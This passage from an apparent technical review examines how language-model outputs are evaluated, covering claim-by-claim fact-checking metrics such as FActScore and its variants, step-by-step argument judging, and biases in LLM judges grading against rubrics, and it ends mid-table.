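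Haiku's labels falsely suggested that conversations become more toxic as they continue, because people address each other more often deeper in a thread. The human labels showed a slight decline. Giving Haiku the parent comment, which shows whom "you" refers to, made the problem worse. Among replies, Haiku's trend exceeded the human one by 1.29 percentage points per level of depth without the parent and by 1.59 with it. The parent made almost no difference for the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5. Human raters who saw the parent still found no rise in toxicity.

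When Haiku also saw the parent comment, it may have responded to new signs, besides the word "you", that two people were arguing. Rewriting "you" removed 67% of its excess trend when it saw comments alone, but rewriting "you" in both comments removed only 25% when it also saw the parent. The second figure comes from a narrower sample, in which at least one of the two comments addressed someone.

Agreement with human raters didn't reveal the bias. When the researchers had Haiku rate comments from 0 to 100 and flagged as many as the humans had, its kappa was 0.31, compared with 0.26 for Google's Gemma 3. But toxicity still rose with depth in Haiku's labels, while it fell in both Gemma's and the human labels.

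## Long answers and arguments checked one claim at a time

A language model's biography of a politician can make thirty or forty factual claims, some right and some wrong. To score such an answer, researchers often split it into short statements and check each one separately. This resembles rating a translation sentence by sentence, except that the checker usually reads a rewritten statement instead of the original text.

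### From a long answer to a percentage

Suppose an answer about an invented doctor, Maria Holt, includes the sentence "She founded the clinic in 1998 and later ran it." Claim-by-claim checking usually has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, which are short statements containing one piece of information each. One of them might be "She founded the clinic in 1998."
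2. The model rewrites each claim so that a reader can understand it without the rest of the answer, for example as "Maria Holt founded the Northfield clinic in 1998." Researchers call this decontextualisation.
3. A search program looks for relevant passages in a trusted source, and a person or a language model decides whether they support the claim.
4. The score is the share of claims that the source supports.

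Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the best-known version of this method. Their formula is

FActScore of an answer = number of atomic claims the source supports ÷ number of atomic claims in the answer.

If 21 of an answer's 30 claims are supported, the answer scores 0.70. A model's FActScore is its average score over the questions it answers.

Min and colleagues split biographies written by three early systems into single claims and had people check each one against Wikipedia. The share of supported claims was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, so a single verdict per sentence would have been too crude. The checkers were fairly reliable, with two people agreeing on 88% to 96% of the claims they both labelled, depending on the system.

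The formula rests on the assumptions that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim is equally important, and that the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, repeats these assumptions.

Because FActScore counts every claim equally, padding can raise an answer's score. If the source supports six of an answer's ten claims, adding ten trivial but true ones raises the score from 60% to 80%. FActScore also does not penalize omissions, so a model can score well by making only a few safe claims.

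### Rewriting and cropping

Cropping a claim from an answer and rewriting it can both remove the surrounding text, but cropping can keep surface cues that rewriting removes. Suppose the answer about Maria Holt had said, "In a stroke of breathtaking vision, Maria Holt founded the Northfield clinic in 1998, and its grateful patients have thrived ever since." Cropping this might leave "In a stroke of breathtaking vision, Maria Holt founded the Northfield clinic", so the checker no longer knows what happened next but still reads the praise. Rewriting it might give "Maria Holt founded the Northfield clinic in 1998", with no praise.

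Rewriting can therefore make a checker less swayed by fluent, confident or clumsy wording. Cropping leaves the remaining wording unchanged, as with the isolated translations and tweets.

But splitting an answer into claims doesn't always remove its style. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and classified five as subjective. One still repeated a journalist's prediction that an actor's achievements would prove as heroic as those of his characters.

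A rewrite can also remove hedges or errors that should affect the grade. If "Holt may have founded the clinic" becomes "Holt founded the clinic", the checker will judge a more confident claim than the answer made. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes how a model might correct an error while splitting the text. If an answer gives the wrong birth date for Lanny Flaherty and the model replaces it with the right one, the answer gets credit for a fact it got wrong.

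### Four true statements about two people

Checking claims separately can also miss errors in how they fit together. Wikipedia has articles about two men called Dick Hanley, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. The table shows how a checker would score a short biography that treated them as one person.

| Statement in the biography | Whose article supports it | Verdict |
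|---|---|---|
| Dick Hanley was a swimmer | The swimmer's | Supported |
| Dick Hanley was born in 1936 | The swimmer's | Supported |
| Dick Hanley had a career in American football | The football figure's | Supported |
| Dick Hanley died in 1970 | The football figure's | Supported |

The biography scores 4/4, but it describes a man who never existed. Two careful checkers would probably still agree on all four verdicts.

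This simplifies a real case from *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024). Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people in Wikipedia. For each name, they gave language models passages that often covered more than one of these people, and the models wrote a biography from them.

Chiang and Lee also proposed a corrected score, D-FActScore. It first groups the claims that a reader would think are about the same person. It then finds the real person who best matches each group and checks every claim in the group against only that person's article. The combined biography of Dick Hanley would score 2/4, whichever man it was matched with.

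Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would distinguish, per biography | People actually described, per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Checking claims separately, as FActScore does, overstated every model's accuracy and ranked two of them in the wrong order. Llama beat Tulu by 2.9 points on FActScore but trailed by 4.8 on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages it was given, which made each claim easy to support. Tulu copied less faithfully but was better at not mixing up different people.

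These gaps are probably larger than they would be for ordinary questions, because Chiang and Lee chose names shared by an average of 4.6 people. Automatic checking also missed much of the problem. Llama's D-FActScore was 8.9 points below its FActScore when the checking was automatic, compared with 16.4 points when people did it.

Grouping claims by person won't catch every false connection. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence in which Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both parts are true, and the only error is the word "because", which disappears when a model splits the sentence into two claims.

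### True events in a misleading order

A text can also suggest a false cause without using the word "because". *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a couple, Amy and Mike, who break up after Mike is violent. Amy later goes out with John. If a retelling puts the outing before the violence, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, even though every event happened.

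Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark called MontageLie from 1,303 such cases. They took summaries of books and television episodes and had a language model break each one into events. They then shuffled the events and had the model write a new story in the shuffled order, presenting each event as happening after the one before. People checked 200 of the misleading stories and found that almost all contained the same events as the original but had a different meaning.

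The benchmark measures how well an evaluator with access to the source text can tell accurate summaries from misleading ones. Its metric, AUC, is the chance that the evaluator scores a randomly chosen accurate summary higher than a randomly chosen misleading one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | What it checks | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Each atomic claim separately | 50.5% |
| AlignScore | Each sentence separately | 56.6% |
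| GPT-4o mini | The whole summary | 64.2% |
| DoveScore | Each claim, and the order of events | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, even though it used the same language model, GPT-4o mini, as the whole-summary evaluation. This was almost inevitable, because the accurate and misleading summaries contain the same events and FActScore ignores their order. But GPT-4o mini wasn't reliable with the whole summary either, scoring only 58.6% when the events were shuffled least. A newer model would probably do better with the whole summary, but no model can detect a wrong order from claims that don't include the order.

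DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues designed, adds the order back as a separate check. It divides the claims into events and descriptions (facts that don't depend on order) and calculates

DoveScore = α × share of events supported × order score + (1 − α) × share of descriptions supported,

where α is the proportion of claims that are events. The order score is 1 minus the share of pairs of events that are in the wrong order. In a made-up summary with four true events and two true descriptions, α is 4/6. If three of the six possible pairs of events are in the wrong order, the order score is 0.5 and DoveScore is 4/6 × 0.5 + 2/6, or 0.67. FActScore would be 1.

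DoveScore was nearly 15 points better than FActScore but only one point better than GPT-4o mini given the whole summary. The order check therefore mostly recovered what splitting the summary into claims had lost.

Zheng and colleagues also tested style by having a model retell the same events with a different narrative technique, such as flashback, while keeping the meaning. The scores barely changed, even when GPT-4o mini judged whole summaries. This kind of style therefore caused little bias for rewriting to remove. But a flashback doesn't make a text sound more learned or confident, so we can't tell from this result whether rewriting would protect a checker from more persuasive prose.

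### How much context to put back

Decontextualisation adds some of the missing information back to each claim. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses a claim that "she" won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough, because a checker might accept evidence about a different Ann Jansson. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" makes it clear which one the answer is about.

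Adding her date of birth and her club would identify her more precisely, but the claim would no longer be atomic, and the checker would need evidence for those details too. An article that confirmed the medal without giving her date of birth would no longer fully support the claim. If the date were wrong, the claim about the medal would fail because of an unrelated error. A claim should therefore include only the context needed to make it unambiguous.

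Gunjal and Durrett call the ideal compromise a "molecular fact". It contains enough information to keep the meaning it had in the answer, and of all the versions of the claim that do this, it is the one the most documents would support. This usually means preferring a well-known detail, such as someone's profession, to an obscure one.

To measure the harm from adding too much detail, they used two existing prompts to rewrite claims from ChatGPT answers so that each could be understood on its own. A model then wrote evidence that supported the original claim but not one of the added details. With the more cautious prompt, 3.9% of all claims changed from supported to unsupported, and with the looser prompt 13.4% did.

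Gunjal and Durrett then read these claims and judged that 44% did contain too much with the cautious prompt (about 1.7% of all claims) and 73% with the looser one (about 9.7%). They designed the evidence to expose the problem, so these figures measure how many claims are vulnerable. Real evidence would often happen to support the extra detail.

Decontextualisation could catch the error about Dick Hanley. "The swimmer Dick Hanley died in 1970" is false, and a checker could find that out without seeing the rest of the biography. It wouldn't fix the problem with the story about Amy and Mike, because describing Amy more fully wouldn't show whether she went out with John before or after the violence. A claim would have to state the order of events.

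Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, try to preserve such connections. Their model reads each sentence with the two sentences before and after it, and makes it understandable on its own. Before splitting the sentence into claims, the model identifies any relationships to keep in them, such as cause, time or comparison.

They compared their method with others on six sets of answers, using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported texts. Their trained model averaged 8.1 claims per text and scored 71.8%. A FActScore-style prompt averaged 22.9 claims and scored 65.5%, while a method that seldom split anything averaged 1.7 and scored about 65.9%. The new instructions alone, without any training, accounted for more than half of the gain over the FActScore-style prompt.

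Splitting a text too finely could do harm partly because mistakes accumulate. In some of these tests, a text counted as supported only if all its claims did. If a checker wrongly rejected 2% of true claims, independently of each other, an accurate text would pass 85% of the time when split into 8 claims but only 63% of the time when split into 23.

### Qualifiers and shared evidence

Decontextualised claims can also be too coarse to score fairly. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, August 2026) proposes keeping the context attached to a claim but scoring it separately. For example, it splits the statement that France had 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments, into a core fact, "France has a population of 64.5 million", and two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion. The checker receives all three together and marks which parts are wrong.

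If only the year were wrong, TriQua would score the statement 2/3, while VeriScore, an earlier method that keeps the whole statement as one claim, would score it 0/1. Partial credit seems fairer when the qualifier is a minor detail, but it can be too generous when the core fact is misleading without the qualifier. For example, a population figure given for the wrong year might be far off for that year.

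On 157 biographies with human-checked claims, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points with its main language model. The average difference was 8.5 points for RefChecker, which splits text into simple three-part facts, and 9.0 for VeriScore. TriQua also had the smallest average error with each of the four other models that Liu and colleagues tried, though RefChecker's scores sometimes correlated better with the human scores.

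The improvement is small, and it is measured against human scores that give the share of atomic claims that are supported. A method could match these scores perfectly and still give full marks to a biography that merges two people. The test therefore shows that qualifiers help TriQua reproduce claim-by-claim scores, but not that they help it detect errors that are missed when claims are checked separately.

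Checking short claims whole worked better than splitting them. When Liu and colleagues supplied the evidence, their main model had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 86.2% when it checked the original claim directly and 85.9% when it used TriQua, which splits the claim. With a smaller model, the scores were 87.6% and 83.5%. TriQua tended to be too strict, because one doubtful part could make it reject an otherwise acceptable claim.

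*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) checks each claim against the passages retrieved for every claim in the answer, whereas most methods use only the passages retrieved for that claim. It then calculates the probability that the claim is true.

In one FactReasoner example, a passage supports a claim with a strength of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a strength of 0.9. FactReasoner treats both passages as almost certainly true and the claim as initially equally likely to be true or false, so it calculates a probability of 0.32 that the claim is true. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises this probability to 0.59.

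On the same biographies, with Llama 3.1 70B as the checker, FactReasoner had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for FActScore. Its estimates of the share of supported claims were off by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with 16 for FActScore. Nearly all of this gain seems to come from sharing evidence across claims. When FactReasoner checked each claim using only the passages retrieved for that claim, its F1 score was 0.71. Letting passages support or contradict each other did not improve results on this dataset.

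FactReasoner doesn't connect the answer's claims to each other, so it has no direct way to detect that two of them can't be about the same person. Sharing evidence between claims could make such mistakes more likely, because a passage about one Dick Hanley could then be used to support claims about the other. FactReasoner also takes more computation. For an answer with 31 claims and three different passages for each, it would need up to 2,883 comparisons between claims and passages, while FActScore would need 31 checks.

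### Listing claims without hiding the answer

A checker can also split an answer into claims while still seeing all of it. In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) had models list the parts of a claim, find evidence for each part and reach an overall verdict in one piece of reasoning. For models trained to reason step by step, this was on average 3.8 percentage points more accurate than asking only for a verdict. Splitting can therefore help a checker be thorough even when nothing is hidden from it, though the checker also still sees the original wording.

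Which text the checker splits into claims can matter more than whether it splits any text at all. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave LLM judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. Some candidates contained only half of the correct answers, which should count as partial support. The table shows how often the judges recognised these incomplete answers in one of the datasets.

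| Judge | Listed the candidate's claims | Judged the candidate as a whole | Listed the reference's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5% | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0% | 46.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5% | 45.5% | 74.5% |

A list of an answer's claims doesn't show what the answer omits, so a judge can approve every claim and miss the gap. The instructions for judging the whole answer also mentioned completeness, while the main instructions for listing its claims didn't. Whole-answer judging still did better when Zhang tried other wordings with Claude Opus 4.6.

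For common misconceptions, where the error is something the answer says, listing the answer's claims was at least as accurate as judging the answer as a whole. Listing claims was also slightly more accurate on 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser standard of completeness. The better method depends on whether incomplete answers should lose marks.

The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) also starts from what a good answer should contain, which experts write down in advance as a set of assertions. Three language models each read the system's output in its original wording and check whether it satisfies the assertions, one at a time, which is close to rubric grading.

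### Arguments judged one step at a time

Judging an argument means deciding whether its conclusion follows, as well as checking its facts, which can often be looked up. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, the research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each of them saw only one step. If they can, people without expertise might be able to check an expert's long argument by sharing the work.

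The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, with several subclaims, each supported by short quotations from the review. Another expert chose quotations to rebut the argument.

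Each judge was supposed to see only one step of an argument. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and up to 200 of rebuttal, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if all its steps did.

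Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. With the best settings, checking arguments one claim at a time gave the right verdict on 34 of them, or 69%. Only one argument for a false claim passed, but 14 of the 24 for true claims failed. Rejecting every argument would have been right 51% of the time. Judges who saw only the main claim, with no argument, couldn't tell true from false.

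How few false claims passed depends heavily on how Ought combined the judgements. The researchers chose the best settings after seeing the results, which relied on roughly the most sceptical judge of each step. Under a more moderate rule, Ought counts nine false claims that passed, although its reported accuracy of 59% implies eight. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and usually leaned towards believing it.

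Some of the misleading arguments worked because they quoted passages out of context. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was supported with quotations from Ebert's review in which he called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". He meant these as insults to immature adults. Other parts of the review showed that the activists were older, for instance by mentioning that one was a college graduate, but the rebuttal had no room for all the scattered evidence. A judge who had read the whole review would probably have understood the insults.

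Some arguments without colourful language also misled judges. In one, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and the judges overlooked this difference. In eight of the nine false positives, Ought thought judges had failed to notice that some evidence was missing. Ambiguous or figurative language contributed to three.

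The experiment combined rewriting and cropping, since the expert wrote the subclaims in their own words and quoted excerpts from Ebert. Both the subclaims and the quotations could mislead, so an argument put into plain statements can still be unsound. Plain statements may make the judge less susceptible to rhetoric, but Ought never compared plain and persuasive versions of the same argument to test this.

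Ought also had no group of judges who saw each argument whole, so we can't tell whether splitting the arguments made people easier or harder to mislead. Seeing a whole argument may not be enough to judge it correctly. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), people read arguments together with counter-arguments, and this didn't help them find the right answer. They too had only limited access to the passage being discussed, so they couldn't easily check a quotation against the text around it.

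## Language models grading one rubric criterion at a time

An LLM judge with a rubric can grade the whole work on one criterion at a time, rather than dividing the work into claims to check separately. Lai and colleagues' experiment similarly had different raters score different qualities of an essay, but this approach is much easier to arrange with an LLM. A developer can send each criterion to the same model in a separate request, which the model processes without access to the others.

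### Two ways to put a rubric to a judge

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner, and a developer wants to grade the reply on three criteria. In per-criterion grading, the judge gets three requests like this one:

> Read the patient's question and the chatbot's reply below. Does the reply meet this criterion: "Warns that taking the two drugs together can cause bleeding"? Answer "met" or "not met" and explain why.

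In whole-rubric grading, it gets a single request:

> Read the patient's question and the chatbot's reply below. For each criterion, answer "met" or "not met" and explain why. (1) Warns that taking the two drugs together can cause bleeding. (2) Advises the patient to speak to a doctor or pharmacist. (3) Uses language a patient would understand.

The complete question and reply follow in both cases, so elegant writing can sway the judge in all four requests. The cases differ in whether the judge can also see the first two criteria, and its own verdicts on them, when it grades the third.

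Grading each criterion in a separate request costs more than grading the whole rubric at once, but the cost rises less than the number of requests. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch had three fast, lower-priced models grade 1,021 responses both ways. Per-criterion grading took 5,003 requests, 4.9 times as many. It cost $1.84 instead of $1.01 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, $20.59 instead of $11.52 with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and $4.18 instead of $3.40 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

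Most of the cost comes from the text a judge writes, and the judge has to reason about every criterion and explain its verdict whether it grades the criteria separately or together. Some providers also charge less for an opening passage that many requests share. Rao and Callison-Burch's requests gave the criterion before the response, so this discount covered little more than the general instructions. A developer could probably save more by putting the response first and the criterion last.

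### Verdicts that depend on the other criteria

Ideally, a judge's verdict on one criterion wouldn't depend on which others are in the list. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper from Peking University and Tencent, calls any such dependence rubric interference. The researchers looked for it by changing the list in four ways while keeping the response the same:

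- expansion, which compares the verdict on a criterion judged alone with the verdict on it in a longer list
- subsetting, which compares a short list with a longer one that contains it
- reordering, which shuffles the list
- noise injection, which adds unrelated criteria written for other conversations

The researchers used HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations that each come with a checklist. The open model Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on every criterion in both modes for only 36% of the conversations. When the researchers repeated an identical evaluation with different random seeds, each model's verdicts matched at least 98% of the time, so random variation can't explain most of the difference between the modes.

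The 36% makes the problem look larger than it is, because one changed verdict is enough to make a conversation inconsistent. Individual verdicts matched 88.7% of the time. If each verdict independently had an 11.3% chance of changing, 38% of conversations with eight criteria would be fully consistent, and 30% of those with ten, the most the researchers used. The 36% also probably comes from about 50 conversations, since the researchers set aside a tenth of the 500 for testing.

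On HealthBench, longer lists hardly changed how often individual verdicts matched the isolated ones. Qwen3-32B's verdicts matched 89.5% of the time with two criteria in the list and 88.4% with eight. The share of conversations in which every verdict matched fell from 80% to 35%, mostly because more verdicts could change. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with scores from 0 to 4, interference grew with longer lists. The average gap between isolated and list grading rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

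It is less clear that the content of the other criteria causes the changes. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B changed 11.3% of its verdicts when it went from one criterion to the full list, 10.0% when the researchers shuffled the list, and 10.8% when they added irrelevant criteria. These rates are similar enough that the model may just be sensitive to any change in the prompt. The paper cites work in which formatting alone moved models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Repeating an identical prompt can't test for this sensitivity. A better test would be to reword the instructions, leave the criteria unchanged, and count how many verdicts change.

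Interference also differs from a halo effect, which pulls the scores for one response towards each other, because it can move scores in any direction. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-14B graded a short answer about business ethics. With separate requests it gave 3 out of 5 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability. With all three criteria in one request it gave 4, 2 and 4, so the total was the same but the scores were further apart. When grading factuality separately, the model described the concept as accurate but noted the lack of a citation. In the joint analysis it wrote that the answer gave no evidence at all.

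### The order of the criteria

A language model that grades a whole rubric at once writes its verdicts one after another. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a criterion's place in the list affects its score. Six open models scored 96 stories on six criteria and 400 news summaries on four. The researchers rotated the list so that every criterion appeared equally often in each position.

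Position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The gap between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged between 0.21 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and the texts. The largest gap was 0.80 points. These judges gave scores without explanations, so the results may not carry over to judges that reason about each criterion before scoring it.

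Removing the order effect improved the scores much less than the size of the effect might suggest. Xu and colleagues averaged each judge's scores over 8 or 12 different orders, then compared this with averaging the same number of runs in one fixed order. The correlation with human ratings rose in all 12 combinations of judge and dataset, but the gain was statistically clear in only six. The largest gain was 0.09, and most were 0.04 or less. Even these gains may overstate the value of removing the bias. The judges gave nearly identical answers when the order stayed the same, so averaging could cancel out errors only when the order varied.

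Grading one criterion at a time removes the effect of the order of the criteria, but the order in which the possible scores are listed can still affect the grade. A typical request describes what each score from 1 to 5 would mean, and Xu and colleagues found that judges favour certain positions in this list too. When they rotated the descriptions so that an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position for 28% of its scores on the summaries, and Gemma-3-27B chose the last for 31%. For prompts with four candidate responses, averaging over different orders instead of using a fixed one changed the top-scoring response for 15% to 41% of them.

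### Halo when one call gives all the scores

Sunkavalli tested directly whether separate calls reduce halo. Six inexpensive models scored 125 Brazilian school essays on the five competencies of the national exam, with one call for each competency. Sunkavalli compared these scores with those the same models had given when a single call covered all five. With separate calls, the median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six models.

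Residual halo is the correlation left among sub-scores after a statistical model has predicted each one from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. A residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. If the model predicts 120 out of 200 for both grammar and argument, and the judge gives 160 for both, each residual is 40. The residuals correlate if a judge that overrates an essay's grammar usually overrates its argument too. Sunkavalli standardised the residuals and averaged the correlations over the ten pairs of competencies.

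An essay's total score should be more dependable when the errors in its criterion scores are less correlated, as with examiners' marks for different items. If the five residuals have equal variances, the variance of their sum is proportional to 5 + 20r, where r is the average correlation. Reducing r from 0.31 to 0.16 would reduce the standard deviation of the sum by 14%. But this assumes the residuals stay the same size. If separate calls made each one 17% larger, the gain would disappear. Sunkavalli reports the effect of separate calls on halo but not on accuracy.

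The test of separate calls was exploratory. Sunkavalli registered the main hypotheses before collecting any data, but added this test afterwards, with the cheapest judges and one set of essays. The judges also returned only numbers. In a single call, each score therefore directly follows the previous ones, with no reasoning in between that might make the judge consider the essay again.

Some of the reduction may come from how random variation affects the scores. The judges ran at a setting that made their answers vary between runs, so a single call that happens to be generous can raise all five scores together, whereas five separate calls vary independently. That is still a benefit, but a developer could get some of it by averaging several whole-rubric calls.

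It is still unclear whether LLM judges show more halo than people. In the planned comparison, residual halo averaged 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for trained human raters, a difference narrowly above the 0.10 that Sunkavalli required. But the judges scored Portuguese essays on five competencies, while the humans scored English essays on different traits. The human average also combined two very different groups, one with almost no halo and one at 0.26.

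Sunkavalli then had 11 judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one statistical model to all the scores from each set of essays. The result reversed:

| Set of English essays | Median LLM judge | Range of LLM judges | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

This comparison is fairer, but it may favour the language models. When the statistical model covers only two human raters, it estimates an essay's quality from their scores, and so treats much of their shared opinion of the essay as quality. With 11 language models added, the estimate mostly reflects the language models' scores. A human who rates an essay higher overall than the language models do will then have positive residuals on every trait, which looks like halo even if the human is right. Sunkavalli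 considers the question unresolved, and acknowledges running the second comparison only after seeing the result of the first. None of this affects the test of separate calls, which compared each judge with itself.

### More independent, but not more accurate

Rao and Callison-Burch made per-criterion grading their main method because earlier work had recommended it to protect against halo. Unlike the halo test, their comparison of the two modes included a human judgement for each of the 5,003 combinations of response and criterion. The nine panels of responses included chemistry answers, learners' essays, chatbot replies and dialogues.

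With three judges and nine panels, there were 27 comparisons. Whole-rubric grading was more accurate in 13, less accurate in 11 and exactly as accurate in three. The difference was statistically clear in only four:

| Judge | Panel | Accuracy, one criterion at a time | Change with the whole rubric (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | ELLIPSE (learners' essays) | 14.1% | +5.9 |
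| Gemini 3.8 Flash | ELLIPSE (learners' essays) | 29.8% | +6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | LFQA (long answers to questions) | 71.6% | −5.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | HelpSteer2 (chatbot replies) | 54.6% | −4.5 |

We would expect one or two clear differences in 27 comparisons by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, the two gains on essays were still clear. Luna's loss on long answers was still clear in one of their two tests, and Gemini's loss was clear in neither. Of the other 23 comparisons, 16 were precise enough to rule out a difference of five points or more, and seven were inconclusive.

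The gains on essays may come from more lenient scoring. Luna's scores averaged 1.28 levels below the human ones with separate requests and 1.05 below with the whole rubric. Gemini's gap shrank from 0.77 to 0.67 levels. A judge that scores far too low will match more human scores if it raises its own a little, even if it is no better at telling strong essays from weak ones. Both judges were still far less accurate than human raters, who matched the average of their colleagues' scores 51.4% of the time.

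Luna's results for individual traits were more mixed. With the whole rubric, its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% for syntax and from 12.0% to 26.0% for vocabulary, but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% for cohesion. Seeing all the traits together may have pulled their scores towards a common level, but changes in accuracy alone can't establish this. Such a pull would raise scores that had been too low and make one that had been about right less accurate.

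The small differences in accuracy conceal many changed verdicts.

| Judge | Verdicts that differed between modes | Verdicts that differed when the whole-rubric request was repeated | Change in accuracy with the whole rubric (points) | Same, without ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | +1.4 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | +0.3 | +1.2 |

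Repeating an identical request also changed many verdicts, so ordinary variation between runs could account for about half or more of the differences between modes. The repeats covered only about a tenth of the responses. On those responses, changing the mode altered more verdicts than repeating the request did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. The two modes ran eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could account for some of this excess.

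On RiceChem, the panel of chemistry answers, every criterion has a yes-or-no verdict, so a changed verdict must go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Luna gave a different verdict 11.8% of the time when it graded with the whole rubric instead of one criterion per request, but its accuracy was only 0.9 points lower. Separate requests therefore corrected roughly 6.4% of the whole-rubric verdicts and made roughly 5.5% wrong.

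Grading each criterion in a separate call can make verdicts more independent without making them more accurate. A judge that rejects both the reasoning and the evidence in an essay because the prose is clumsy may do the same in two separate calls, since it reads the same prose in both. Of the judge's errors, separate calls remove only those that one verdict causes in another. They also remove the help that one verdict can give another, and in these data the two effects seem to have nearly cancelled out.

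Grading each criterion in a separate call also didn't stop different models from making the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 84 verdicts that Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of written answers, got wrong with high confidence. The three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time with per-criterion grading and 96.8% with the whole rubric. Independent errors would have given about 50%.

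These results may not apply to much longer rubrics. The HealthBench panel here averaged two criteria per reply, and the rubric-interference experiment used up to ten. In another panel, each dialogue had ten criteria and the grading mode made no clear difference, but that panel contained only 25 dialogues. Rao and Callison-Burch also didn't try whole-rubric grading with the more expensive models.

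### Are isolated verdicts the right standard?

The researchers who measured rubric interference also developed a way to reduce it, called Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA). It treats a model's isolated verdicts as the standard and trains the model to reproduce them when it sees the whole rubric:

1. The model grades a response on the full list, writing a short analysis and a verdict for each criterion.
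2. A slowly updated copy of the model processes each analysis with only the relevant criterion in its prompt, and calculates how probable each word would be.
3. Training moves the model's own word probabilities, calculated with the full list in the prompt, closer to the copy's. A second part of the training keeps the verdicts and the format intact.

The method needs no human labels, and it often made the two modes more consistent. On ResearchQA, the share of responses for which all of Qwen3-8B's scores matched rose from 22% to 59%, but Qwen3-32B's share on HealthBench stayed at 36%.

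But the isolated verdicts may not be better. The case for them rests on their stability when the model repeats them, which is evidence of reliability, not validity. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* acknowledges that related criteria may sometimes supply useful context, and that its method can't distinguish such help from harmful interference.

It is easy to see how that could happen. If the rubric for the reply about ibuprofen also asks whether the safety advice is complete, a judge that has just noticed the missing warning about bleeding is less likely to call the advice complete. By the paper's definition this is interference, yet it makes the verdict better. The whole rubric can also show the judge where one criterion ends and another begins. If clear language has its own criterion, clumsy wording needn't count against the medical content.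 A judge that sees only the criterion on content has nowhere else to record that the reply was hard to read. (Rezaei and Lovorn's human markers did have a separate place for spelling and still let it affect their other scores, so this might not help much.)

The only outside check on the verdicts was another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The table shows how often each model's verdicts matched GPT-4.1's on HealthBench.

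| Model | Isolated verdicts | Whole-rubric verdicts | Whole-rubric verdicts after SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
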